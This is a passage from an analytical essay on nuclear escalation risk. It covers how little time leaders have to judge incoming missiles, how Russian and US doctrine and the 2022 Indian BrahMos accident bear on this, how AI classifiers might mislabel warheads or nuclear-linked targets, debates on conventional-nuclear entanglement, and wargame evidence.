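The president can ask for more information until about minute 17. After that it is too late to fire the silo missiles before the attack lands. Nobody can countermand the order once the Pentagon has sent it, according to Lewis in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* A president who waits may lose the silo missiles but could still retaliate with submarines and bombers. In Blair's timeline, US submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already exploded, and bombers attack hours later.

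Estimates of the president's thinking time vary. Blair's timeline allows about seven minutes, a Congressional Research Service primer cites estimates of less than ten, and Lewis gives two or three at best. The estimates may differ partly because they start the clock at different points. Blair's seven minutes begin at minute 10, but the radars may not confirm the attack until minute 15. A president who insisted on radar confirmation would then have about two minutes left. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in half the time.

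The people most likely to know why a missile might be conventional could also miss the discussion. Blair writes that senior advisers, such as the secretaries of state and defence, sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events.

### Five minutes between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are so close that a missile could land before this procedure reached the president. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated in *Early Warning in South Asia* that a ballistic missile could fly from one country to the other in as little as 300 seconds. They found that a warning system would at best give its operators enough time to confirm that the signal was real. Leaders would have no time to discuss it, so any response before impact would have to be automatic.

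A type of early-warning radar that India has imported could determine a missile's course within 110 seconds of launch, according to Scientific American. On the shortest flight, that leaves 190 seconds before impact. The magazine also reports that American specialists once needed eight minutes to work out that a warning was false, which is longer than that entire flight. Typical flights are not much longer. NTI, a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes and an Indian Pralay would reach Islamabad in under six.

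A faster classifier would therefore be of limited help, because the flight is too short for a prime minister to consult anyone, even if the classifier were perfect and instant. The short flight also protects against mistakes, because a state that cannot fire before impact has to find out what the missile was. That protection would disappear if either country automated its response, and a wrong label could then start a nuclear war without anyone deciding to.

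Cruise missiles can leave even less time, because they can fly below a radar's horizon. Ignoring hills, a ground radar first sees a missile at a distance of roughly

distance in km = 4.1 × (√radar height + √missile height), with heights in metres

A radar 20 metres above the ground would detect a missile flying at 15 metres from about 34 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 2.8 times the speed of sound, roughly the top speed of India's BrahMos cruise missile, would arrive 36 seconds later.

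This makes a Pakistani account of the fighting in May 2025 physically plausible. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said that when an Indian BrahMos hit the Nur Khan air base, Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to determine whether the attack was nuclear, according to the Northeast Herald's *Pakistan had 30-45 seconds to respond* (2025). He is a politician and was praising President Trump's part in ending the conflict, so his figure should not be treated as a measurement.

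### How doctrine sets the cost of a false alarm

A false "nuclear" label can start a nuclear war directly only if the state is prepared to fire before impact.

| Policy | What a false label could cause before impact | What waiting could cost in a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | A nuclear launch | Nothing, since the state does not wait |
| Prepare on warning, fire after a nuclear explosion | A higher alert, which the opponent may notice | Some missiles and perhaps some leaders |
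| Keep warheads in storage and reply later | Movement of warheads, if there is time | More of the force, unless it is well hidden |

Let p be the probability that the missile is nuclear, F the harm done by firing in response to a false alarm, and L the extra harm from waiting if the attack is real. Firing early does less expected harm than waiting only if

p × L > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F ÷ (F + L)

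If waiting were as harmful as starting a nuclear war by mistake, leaders would need to be more than 50% sure that an attack was nuclear before firing. If waiting were a tenth as harmful, they would need to be about 91% sure, and if it were a hundredth as harmful, about 99%. Nobody can measure either harm, but waiting is less harmful for a state with well-protected forces, so it can ignore a doubtful label.

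Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested. They note that a president can always choose not to fire and keep gathering information, and that there is less pressure to hurry when nuclear forces can survive an attack. They still want the United States to keep the option of a prompt launch, which they think helps deter an attack. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service argue that this option could turn a false warning into a war. Defenders of the option answer that a president would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. That answer is more convincing for a calm period than for a conventional war already under way.

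### Russian doctrine on ambiguous attacks

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) includes attacks still in the air among the conditions for possible nuclear use. One condition is "reliable data" on the launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies, and another is a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the border.

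Neither condition requires a nuclear warhead. The ballistic-missile condition sets no minimum number of missiles, while the other applies only to a "massive" attack, a term the document does not define. A program that could tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones therefore could not determine from that alone whether either condition applied. Other errors could matter more, such as mistaking a satellite launch for an attack or counting decoys as cruise missiles.

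The doctrine also allows a nuclear response to conventional aggression that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*.

In August 2020, Major General Andrei Sterlin and Colonel Alexander Khryapin of the Russian General Staff wrote in the military's newspaper that nobody could determine whether an approaching ballistic missile was nuclear, so "any attacking missile will be perceived as carrying a nuclear warhead". They added that Russia's leaders would receive the launch data automatically but would then choose their response "depending on the evolving situation" (quoted in Air Force Times, *Russia warns it will see any incoming missile as nuclear*, 2020).

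Both documents are also meant to frighten opponents. The officers were warning the United States against long-range conventional missiles, and the doctrine lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among its principles. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM, argues that the 2024 revision was an attempt to intimidate NATO and did not make nuclear use in the Ukraine war more likely.

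On 19 November 2024, the day Putin approved Russia's revised nuclear doctrine, Ukraine fired American-made ATACMS ballistic missiles into Russia. The launch fit the wording of the doctrine's ballistic-missile condition. Russia responded two days later with a conventional Oreshnik strike on Dnipro. According to the defence publisher Janes, Putin called the strike a response to Ukraine's long-range attacks. This was an early test of the condition, but Russia knew that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, so it had little reason to suspect a nuclear warhead.

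### Waiting for the explosion

Russia's procedures may be more cautious than its declarations. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains how the Soviet practice of waiting for nuclear explosions worked:

1. The warning system raised an alarm and graded it, for example as "a single target" or "a massive launch".
2. The duty officer at the General Staff's command centre called the political and military leaders.
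3. If they agreed, they sent a "preliminary command". In peacetime the equipment could not physically carry out a launch order, and this command made it able to do so.
4. The General Staff waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions.
5. The leaders could then order a launch or decide not to reply.

Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even after a single nuclear explosion if they took it for an accident. They could wait because they did not need to save every missile. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

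The explosion is a far better test of whether a warhead is nuclear than any classifier, because a conventional warhead cannot produce a nuclear explosion, however it was classified in flight. The Russian officers' statement is compatible with waiting for that test, since the military could assume that every approaching missile was nuclear, raise its alert, and still hold fire until impact.

Outsiders do not know how far this still applies. Podvig writes that Russia's doctrines of 2020 and 2024 clearly indicate that it could launch on warning data alone, and that the Soviet system technically allowed this too. But he sees no change in the factors that made the Soviet Union wait, such as Russia's geography, and he suspects the basic procedure has stayed the same.

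### Russian missiles fired at Ukraine

Russia has fired dual-capable missiles at Ukraine throughout the war, including the ground-launched Iskander and the Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile. Janes reported that the attack on Dnipro on 21 November 2024 also included Kinzhals and Kh-101 cruise missiles. Large salvos have continued. *Large-scale Russian missile attack on Kyiv strikes power plants, residential buildings* (Ivanyshyn, 2026) describes a ballistic-missile attack on 13–14 October that killed five people.

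Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so mistaking a conventionally armed Iskander for a nuclear-armed one could not lead it to launch a nuclear strike. It needs to know where the missile will land and whether its air defences can shoot it down, and neither depends much on the type of warhead. Nuclear-armed governments watching the launches could take into account that Russia had fired the same types of missile with conventional warheads many times, and that analysts had seen no sign that it normally mated nuclear warheads with such launchers.

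A long run of conventional launches is useful evidence only while Russia's intentions stay the same. Suppose Russia had fired 1,000 such missiles, all conventional. The rule of three divides three by the number of trials, so the nuclear share would probably be below 0.3%. But the rule assumes that the next launch resembles the earlier ones, and a decision to use a nuclear weapon would break that assumption without changing anything a radar could detect. The same run of launches could therefore lead an observer to mistake the first nuclear missile for a conventional one.

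The Oreshnik was a harder case in 2024 because Russia had never used it before, but Washington had three kinds of reassurance. The Pentagon had been briefing Ukraine for days about a possible attack, and the United States had told its allies that Russia might test such a missile, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia pre-notified US of 'Oreshnik' missile strike before attack on Dnipro*. Russia then gave 30 minutes' notice through a channel that the two countries maintain to reduce nuclear risks. The Pentagon also saw no change in Russia's nuclear posture and made none in its own, as TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported.

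The Kremlin said it was not obliged to send the notice because no agreement covers intermediate-range missiles, according to TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*, so a future launch might come without notice. A notice also does not prove what a missile carries, since a state planning a nuclear attack could lie. The November 2024 notice was believable partly because it matched the other evidence.

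Ukraine's mistaken "intercontinental" label did no nuclear harm, but Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, and the United States, which did, had received a warning.

Russia used the Oreshnik twice more in 2026, near Lviv in January and at Bila Tserkva, south of Kyiv, on 24 May. By then observers had seen it arrive with a conventional payload, and they sometimes anticipated its launch. Orlova (2026), in *Russia May Launch Oreshnik Missile at Ukraine on Friday, Air Force Warns*, reported a public warning on 12 June, amid reports of launch drills. According to Mukhina, no Oreshnik strike had followed by 11 September.

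### The BrahMos that India fired by accident

On 9 March 2022 one nuclear-armed state fired a missile into another by mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the flight:

| Pakistani time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:43:43 | Pakistan's air force detects a fast object 104 km inside India |
| 18:46:45 | The object crosses the border, after turning towards Pakistan |
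| 18:50:29 | It crashes near the town of Mian Channu |

Pakistan detected the missile 3 minutes and 2 seconds before it crossed the border, and it crashed 3 minutes and 44 seconds after crossing. The missile had probably already been in the air for some time when Pakistan detected it. Indian officials said that it came from near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from the point of detection. At the reported speed of at least 2.5 times the speed of sound, it would have covered that distance in roughly four minutes. If India is right, Pakistan missed the early part of the flight and misjudged the launch site.

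India did not use its military hotline, according to Pakistani officials, and took two days to issue a public statement. Its Defence Ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable" (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022). Indian officials later blamed human error.

Pakistan could more easily treat the missile as conventional because the two countries were at peace, there was only one missile, and it hit nothing of military importance. Pakistan's officers said they did not shoot it down because their peacetime rules differ from their wartime ones. They called it unarmed at a briefing the next day (Dawn, 2022), by which time they could examine the wreckage. What they believed during the flight is not public.

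Recognising the missile might not have helped either. The debris and flight data suggest it was a BrahMos, which US Air Force intelligence lists as conventional. But the Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* cites an unnamed Pakistani official who described the missile as nuclear-capable, and many Indian media reports describe it the same way. A classifier that correctly identified a BrahMos could therefore have displayed either "conventional" or "dual-capable", depending on which list its developers used.

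Pakistan showed only partial restraint. It did not publicly threaten to retaliate, according to *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan* (Gluck, 2022), but it reportedly grounded all aircraft for nearly six hours and kept front-line bases and strike aircraft on high alert until 14 March. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the same accident could have been very dangerous during the India–Pakistan crisis of 2019.

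### How much the record can show

Russia's missile launches at Ukraine and India's accidental launch of a missile into Pakistan in 2022 show that ambiguity about a warhead does not by itself cause a nuclear response. They are weaker evidence about wars between nuclear-armed states, because Ukraine could not reply with nuclear weapons, Russia was not firing at a nuclear state's forces, and India's launch was a single missile in peacetime.

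The fighting of May 2025 is a closer match. India deliberately struck targets in nuclear-armed Pakistan, including an air base, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability Under Pressure*, concludes that the crisis tested nuclear deterrence but did not break it. She also thinks India now expects Pakistan to absorb limited attacks, which could encourage more of them. But this was one conflict that lasted only days, so it cannot show how leaders would judge missiles after weeks of losses.

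People also had information that a missile's track does not contain.

| What people knew | Case | Known before impact? | In the missile's sensor data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia had fired the same types conventionally for years | Iskander and Kinzhal | Yes | No |
| Russia had announced the launch | Oreshnik, 2024 | Yes | No |
| Russia's nuclear posture looked normal | Oreshnik, 2024 | Probably | No |
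| The countries were at peace | BrahMos, 2022 | Yes | No |
| Only one missile was flying | BrahMos, 2022 | Apparently | Yes |

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) argues that AI lacks the context to interpret ambiguous acts, especially where politics and culture matter. Its examples are fictional wars, so this is an argument rather than an empirical finding. The argument applies well to a program that receives only radar and infrared data. A language model could also read launch notices and intelligence reports, but only if someone gave it access to them. A model that never received a launch notice would be no better informed than the Russian radar crew in 1995, who hadn't received one either.

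### What a "probably nuclear" label could change

There is no public record of a government receiving a false nuclear label from AI during a real attack, so the effects can only be inferred. The most direct effect would be on who takes part in the decision. Under the American procedure, the president hears of a possible attack only if the warning teams have at least medium confidence. If the label raised their confidence from "no" to "medium", a doubtful case would reach the president within minutes, before anyone had checked it against what diplomats or intelligence officers knew.

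The label would also be hard to correct. In 1979 and 1980, officers dismissed false alarms after checking the sensors and finding that they had detected no missiles. If a conventional missile is in the air, the same check will confirm that it exists. An officer may take that as support for the label, although it doesn't show whether the warhead is nuclear. In many cases, the first clear evidence of the error would come when the missile hit.

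If the program used political tension as an input, officers might count the tension twice. Suppose the odds that a missile is nuclear are 1 to 999 in calm times and ten times higher in a crisis. The correct probability in the crisis is about 1%. If the program has already made that adjustment and an officer multiplies the odds by ten again, the estimate rises to about 9%.

If a state waits for an explosion before launching, even a false label assigned with high confidence should not cause a launch, but leaders might still prepare for one. Podvig notes that the threshold for Russia's preliminary command is not prohibitively high, because the command does not order a launch. An opponent who noticed the preparations could raise its own alert, and each side might then see the other's alert as evidence that the label was right.

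A label could also calm frightened leaders and prevent a false alarm, if the program correctly recognised a missile type that has no nuclear version. But the nuclear and conventional versions of a missile like the DF-26 may look the same to sensors, so "probably nuclear" would mostly be a guess about the opponent's intentions, presented as though a sensor had measured it.

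## When a conventional strike damages nuclear forces

The errors described so far are ones a defender makes about an incoming weapon. An attacker can also misidentify its target. If its software labels a nuclear launcher, command post or radio relay as conventional, a commander who wants to keep the war conventional may destroy part of the opponent's nuclear force without knowing it.

### From a missed label to a strike

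Several people have to miss a classification error before it leads to a strike. A detector finds a nuclear launcher in a satellite image, and a classifier labels it conventional. Planners add it to a target list and choose a weapon. Before a commander approves the strike, staff may compare the target with a list of nuclear sites to avoid, but a mislabelled launcher will not be on that list. Afterwards the attacker records the loss of a conventional launcher, and the victim, who knows it was nuclear, may never learn that the attacker did not. An outdated database entry can pass through the same steps, as apparently happened at Minab.

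Even a very accurate classifier leaves a large risk when there are many targets. Take again a force of 100 launchers, 20 of them nuclear. Suppose the software recognises all 80 conventional launchers and 18 of the nuclear ones, so it is 98% accurate. The attacker sees 82 "conventional" launchers and destroys 30 of them, chosen at random. The two mislabelled launchers both survive only if they are among the 52 that the attacker spares, so

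P(at least one nuclear launcher destroyed) = 1 − (52 ÷ 82) × (51 ÷ 81) ≈ 60%

The attacker could insist on more certainty before bombing anything, but it would then spare more conventional launchers, which could keep firing at its forces.

Some objects have no correct label on a list that offers only "nuclear" and "conventional". One radio transmitter may send orders both to attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, and to the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Suppose a classifier gives it raw scores of 3 for "conventional" and 2 for "nuclear". The formula that makes the scores add up to 1 converts these to 73% and 27%, and a busy analyst sees a conventional transmitter. Developers can instead score each category separately:

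score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−raw score))

The same raw scores then become 95% and 88%, which suggests that the transmitter has both roles. This helps only if the program has some evidence of the nuclear role, and a picture of an antenna does not show whose orders the antenna transmits.

### Acton's three mechanisms

A conventional strike that damages nuclear forces can cause escalation even if the target was classified correctly. In *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) write that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan conventional attacks on entangled targets, because destroying them would help to win a conventional war. Acton calls such attacks on command and warning systems "incidental" because they are not intended to damage nuclear capabilities. His 2018 article names three mechanisms through which they could lead to a nuclear crisis: crisis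 instability, misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window.

Crisis instability arises when a state fears that it is about to lose its ability to retaliate. Suppose Russia puts nuclear-armed bombers in the air to protect them from attack on the ground. American forces mistake them for conventional bombers on their way to attack NATO and shoot them down. Russia now worries about the rest of its nuclear force and sends its mobile missiles out of their bases. The United States sees the missiles move and concludes that Russia may be about to use them. Acton and colleagues think that in extreme circumstances Russia might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into backing down.

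The bombers in this scenario were misidentified, but other attacks could cause the same fear without an error. A country may be unable to tell whether an enemy navy is hunting its attack submarines or its missile submarines. The United States might also bomb a Russian early-warning radar because the radar tracks American satellites. If Russia lost its warning satellites, it might start the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles so that it could fire them quickly if it lost its radars too.

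A misinterpreted warning occurs when the victim mistakes a conventional attack for preparation for a nuclear one. For example, China might disable American communication satellites to disrupt air operations near Taiwan. If the same satellites carry nuclear orders, Washington may believe that China is about to launch a nuclear attack and wants to prevent a reply. The victim of a computer intrusion may also mistake a program that only collects intelligence for one meant to sabotage its systems.

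The damage-limitation window can lead to escalation even if nobody expects a nuclear attack soon. If a war turns nuclear, the United States plans to destroy as many of the opponent's nuclear weapons as it can and to intercept some of the rest. To find mobile missiles, it needs satellites and communications systems that also serve conventional forces. If a conventional attack destroyed some of these systems, U.S. officials might fear that the plan would soon become impossible and feel they had to act at once. They might bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside the opponent's territory or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

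Acton agrees with the possible objection that the plan would fail, and later added a preface to his article to say so. He thinks the United States could not deprive China or Russia of the ability to retaliate, now or in the foreseeable future. But his argument requires only that leaders be reluctant to give up the option, perhaps because they do not understand how unlikely it is to work.

The danger of an incidental attack depends partly on the victim's launch plans. Acton warned in 2019 that if China adopted a policy of launching under attack, American strikes on Chinese warning sensors could make Beijing fear that it had to use its weapons or lose them. This concern is more relevant now that China's missile force practises launching on warning. New weapons could also make more sensors into targets. Satellites are probably the best way to detect the launch of long-range glide weapons, so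 if the United States deployed conventional ones, it would have a new reason to attack Russian satellites that may previously have had no role in a conventional war.

### A US–China war over Taiwan

In *Would China Go Nuclear?*, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2017) examines what an American campaign might do to China's nuclear forces. She calls the danger "conventional counterforce", the use of conventional weapons to destroy or endanger an opponent's nuclear forces. She argues that China might come to see limited nuclear use as its least bad response, despite its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The table draws on her later testimony to a US commission, *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* (Talmadge, 2021).

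| What US forces might do to win the conventional war | Effect on China's nuclear forces |
|---|---|
| Bomb conventional DF-21 missiles | May damage roads, depots or command networks that nuclear DF-21 units share |
| Bomb DF-26 launchers | Destroys launchers that could have fired nuclear missiles |
| Destroy the transmitters that direct attack submarines | Cuts leaders off from the missile submarines |
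| Sink attack submarines | Removes the missile submarines' escorts |
| Destroy radars and air defences | Opens routes for a surprise attack on nuclear forces |

A better classifier might help with the DF-21, though the nuclear version may no longer be in service. It would do little about the rest, because American planners could know exactly what they were bombing and still have good conventional reasons to bomb it.

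Talmadge considered such a war unlikely to threaten China's intercontinental missiles directly, since most were out of the way, with several brigades far to the west. She did not find that the war would disarm China, but she worried about how the separate losses would look together to its leaders in the middle of the fighting. Having lost many regional missiles, part of their air defences and contact with their submarines, they might conclude that Washington was targeting the nuclear force itself. Even so, in 2021 Talmadge called the risk of Chinese nuclear use very low in absolute terms, though growing.

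Talmadge's argument depends most on what Chinese leaders would believe, and the evidence for this is also the thinnest. Leveringhaus (2017), in *Article Review 85*, praises the military analysis but objects that her account of Chinese views comes from strategists rather than the current leadership, and is at least a decade old. Talmadge's historical example is the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, when China apparently put nuclear weapons on alert because it feared an attack. Leveringhaus replies that China was just emerging from the worst of the Cultural Revolution, and that historians have not yet fully explored the archives.

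Others think Talmadge exaggerates the danger. In 2015, Dennis Blair, a retired US admiral, put the odds of a US–Chinese nuclear exchange "somewhere between nil and zero". In a letter in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), he complained that she had ignored both sides' very high threshold for using nuclear weapons. Neither view has been tested, because the two countries have never fought each other while both had nuclear weapons.

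### When the AI works

AI can contribute to these dangers without mislabelling anything. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) applies a Cold War framework by the political scientist Barry Posen, who identified three causes of inadvertent escalation: weapons that one side considers defensive and the other threatening, confusion in war, and military plans that favour attack. Johnson argues that AI could make all three worse. It could help conventional forces find mobile launchers and submarines, leave leaders less time to decide, and let outsiders spread false reports during a crisis.

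Johnson argues that an opponent's beliefs about such weapons matter more than how well they work. He reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate figures, and compares this with Soviet worries about American missiles in the Cold War. A country could therefore fear for its launchers even if the software can barely find them. This argument rests on theory and analysts' writings, and no crisis has yet tested it.

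SIPRI adds that good tracking could also make the attacker bolder, but expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term. India, North Korea and Pakistan may have more to fear. A simple calculation shows why size matters. If an attacker finds and destroys each launcher with probability q, and the results are independent,

P(all n launchers destroyed) = qⁿ

| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 20 launchers | All of 200 launchers |
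|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |

An attack on the small force would be reckless at a 90% success rate but would probably succeed at 99%. The larger force would probably still have at least one launcher left. Real results would not be fully independent, since one good decoy or one broken code could affect many launchers at once.

The next table separates the paths that need an error from those that do not.

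| What the attacker does | Is its label wrong? | Why the victim might escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs a nuclear launcher it believes is conventional | Yes | The attack on its nuclear force looks deliberate |
| Bombs a transmitter with both roles | Perhaps, if the list has no category for both | It has lost contact with some nuclear forces |
| Hunts attack submarines | No | It fears for its missile submarines |
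| Tracks nuclear launchers without attacking them | No | It doubts that they would survive a war |

More accurate software would prevent some strikes on nuclear launchers mislabelled as conventional, but an attacker cannot easily prove that it tracks nuclear launchers only to avoid hitting them.

### Ukraine's attacks on Russian bombers and radars

Ukraine's deliberate attacks on Russian nuclear-capable forces provide evidence about how a nuclear power reacts to such strikes, but not about classification errors. In its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks parked nearby, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). The bombers at these bases also fired conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine had a conventional reason to destroy them. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025)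 reports that the attack on Ukrainka, one of the five bases, failed because munitions exploded on the way there.

AI's part in the attack is not entirely clear. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that Ukraine trained the drones' software at a museum of long-range aviation in Poltava to recognise aircraft and strike them where it would do the most damage. Chatham House describes the drones as remotely operated. The two accounts are compatible if people flew the drones and software helped them aim. The museum also let the developers photograph real aircraft from any angle, an opportunity that programs for recognising nuclear forces usually lack.

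Estimates of the damage differ, partly because they count different things. Ukraine claimed 41 aircraft damaged or destroyed, a figure that Russia called exaggerated. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025) counts 11 destroyed bombers, as do Kristensen and colleagues. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed aircraft of all types and that drone footage showed up to 23. Satellite images that CBS News (2025) examined also showed intact aircraft with unusual objects on top. The objects may have been meant to confuse image-recognition software, but the images cannot show whether they did.

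Three months later, about 20% of Russia's combat-ready long-range bombers were out of action, according to The Insider's *Caught in the "Spiderweb"* (2025). Russia had moved its bomber fleet to the Far East, which made missile attacks on Ukraine slower to organise and more expensive. Acton and colleagues had predicted that a state would try to protect its surviving forces, and feared that an opponent might mistake this for preparation for nuclear war. There is no public sign that Washington made that mistake.

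SIPRI reports that Ukraine has also used AI-enabled drones against Russian early-warning radar, but it does not describe the AI's role or the damage. These strikes are closer to Acton's scenarios than the attack on the bombers was, because Russia needs such radars to detect an American nuclear attack. Russia did not respond to them with nuclear weapons either, but SIPRI links the mention of drones in Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine to concern about growing drone incursions.

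Russia's restraint is weak evidence of how it would respond to a similar attack by the United States. Ukraine could not follow its drone attack with a nuclear strike, and Russia still had its missiles and submarines, so Moscow had little reason to think it was about to lose its ability to retaliate.

### Kroenig and Massa's objection

Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, doubt that entanglement creates much danger. *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (Kroenig and Massa, 2021) argues that most theories of entanglement rest on the "use it or lose it" idea that a state that expects to lose its nuclear weapons will fire them first. They consider this a false choice because the state could also negotiate, surrender, fight on with conventional weapons, hide its missiles, send submarines to sea, or raise its nuclear alert and hope that the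 opponent backs down.

Firing would usually be the worst of these options, because an opponent whose own nuclear forces can survive would retaliate. In their view, a limited strike would not solve the problem, because it pressures an opponent mainly through the threat of further strikes, and a state with vulnerable forces may have little left to threaten with. They also see a contradiction in the "use it or lose it" theory, which assumes that a frightened state would attack an opponent able to retaliate, even though most strategists believe that such an ability deters nuclear attack.

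Kroenig and Massa then consider how the United States would respond in a similar position. They point out that Russian nuclear-capable bombers regularly fly near NATO countries, yet hardly any Western analyst would advise a US president to respond with a nuclear strike. They see no reason to expect worse judgement from Chinese or Russian leaders. They add that China keeps tight central control over its warheads and, when they wrote, had no robust early-warning system. China's early-warning system has since improved, which weakens that part of the argument.

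A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres per hour covers 100 kilometres in six minutes. In that time the defender would have to identify the bomber, inform its own leaders, decide, send the order and launch. Kroenig and Massa think this is feasible only if a state has automated its response or given local commanders launch authority in advance, and they say that no nuclear-armed state has such a plan.

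Kroenig and Massa even suggest that entanglement could make nuclear war less likely. Dual-capable missiles give an attacker more targets to destroy in a disarming strike, and an attacker that fears escalation may leave those missiles alone. But the attacker will fear escalation only if it believes the theory that they reject, as they partly acknowledge.

Their historical cases are the most direct evidence on either side:

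| Conflict | What happened | Limits as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Korean War | Soviet pilots fought American bombers of nuclear-capable types while US leaders made nuclear threats | The bombers were not attacking Soviet nuclear forces |
| Gulf War, 1991 | The United States used B-52s and Tomahawks and wrecked Iraq's command system, but Iraq did not use its chemical weapons | Iraq had no nuclear weapons |
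| India and Pakistan, 1999 and 2019 | India bombed with Mirage 2000s, a nuclear-capable type | The fighting was limited and threatened neither side's nuclear force |

Kroenig and Massa concede that no large war between nuclear powers has ever tested the theory, and that dual-capable weapons have never been in a position to disarm an opponent. The cases are therefore good evidence that states do not treat every nuclear-capable aircraft as a nuclear attack, but much weaker evidence of how a state would react if its launchers and command posts were being destroyed.

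### Replies to the objection

In *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, Bahney and Péczeli (2021) agree that major powers have used and threatened to use dual-capable weapons for decades without nuclear escalation. They see the main danger in attacks on command and warning systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Leaders may be tempted to launch cyberattacks or attack satellites early in a crisis, because such attacks cause few deaths, may be reversible and can stay out of public view. Since the Cold War, states have removed many of the backups that would make such an attack less alarming.

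Part of the disagreement is about where escalation begins. Kroenig and Massa include nuclear threats, higher alert levels and the dispersal of missiles among the alternatives to nuclear war. Acton sees these as early steps towards nuclear war, because the opponent may misread them. Both sides could be right that a leader would choose one of these steps first, but they disagree about how likely the crisis would be to stop there.

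A simple model can show what it would take for a limited nuclear strike to look like the least bad option. Let p be the chance, in the leaders' minds, that a disarming attack is coming, and s the chance that a limited strike would make the opponent stop. Assume that a nuclear attack by the opponent would do the same harm whether or not the leaders fired first. Waiting then risks that harm with probability p and striking risks it with probability 1 − s, so striking makes sense only if

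s > 1 − p

If leaders think there is a 10% chance of a disarming attack, a limited strike needs better than a 90% chance of success, and Kroenig and Massa's objection looks very strong. But conventional attacks can raise that 10% estimate. If bombing mislabelled nuclear launchers raised it to 60%, a limited strike with just over a 40% chance of success would seem worth trying. The model leaves out the harm of losing the conventional war, which would make a limited strike more tempting. Kroenig and Massa accept that a leader facing invasion might threaten or use nuclear weapons to end the war, but regard this as a separate problem from entanglement.

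They also accept that entanglement might cause accidents if a state that feared for its forces raised its alert level or let local commanders launch. They say this may deserve further study.

### Wargames on vulnerable nuclear command

The largest experiment on such fears, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), involved 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and considered being the first to use nuclear weapons.

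The researchers randomly gave teams different information about computer weaknesses in nuclear command. Some learned that they could probably disable the neighbour's ability to launch, some that the neighbour could probably disable theirs, some both, and some neither. The "use it or lose it" theory predicts that teams that learned only of their own weakness would be the quickest to fire.

| What the team was told | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
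|---|---|---|
| Neither side has a weakness | 28% | 0% |
| Only its own system is vulnerable | 28% | 0% |
| Only the neighbour's system is vulnerable | 41% | 21% |
| Both systems are vulnerable | 38% | 11% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams that could attack the neighbour's command system used them. Each group had about 29 teams, so 21% is only about six teams, but chance alone would seldom confine nuclear use to the two groups with that ability. Teams that knew only of their own weakness often became more cautious, partly because they doubted their weapons would work. This supports Kroenig and Massa's view that vulnerability alone does not make it sensible to fire first.

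The results for attackers are less reassuring. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with a one-sided advantage launched a cyberattack on the neighbour's command system, as did 92% of the teams in the group where both sides were vulnerable. More than 30% of the teams without a cyberweapon of this kind still included one in their plans. Of the 43 teams whose plans for the second scenario explicitly described attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, 19 combined the cyberattack with other kinds of strikes, and only four planned other strikes without it.

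Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's own weapon was more dangerous than fear of the opponent's. If that applies to AI, a commander who believes software has found all the opponent's launchers may be more dangerous than one who knows it makes mistakes. This is an analogy, since their war game involved cyberattacks and had no target recognition.

The game also had no live opponent to respond to each move, and only about 16% of the players said they had nuclear expertise. People may take risks in a three-hour game that they would not take in office, or be more cautious because they know that others will read their plans. The European Leadership Network has called for governments and funders to support more experimental wargames on how AI affects such decisions.

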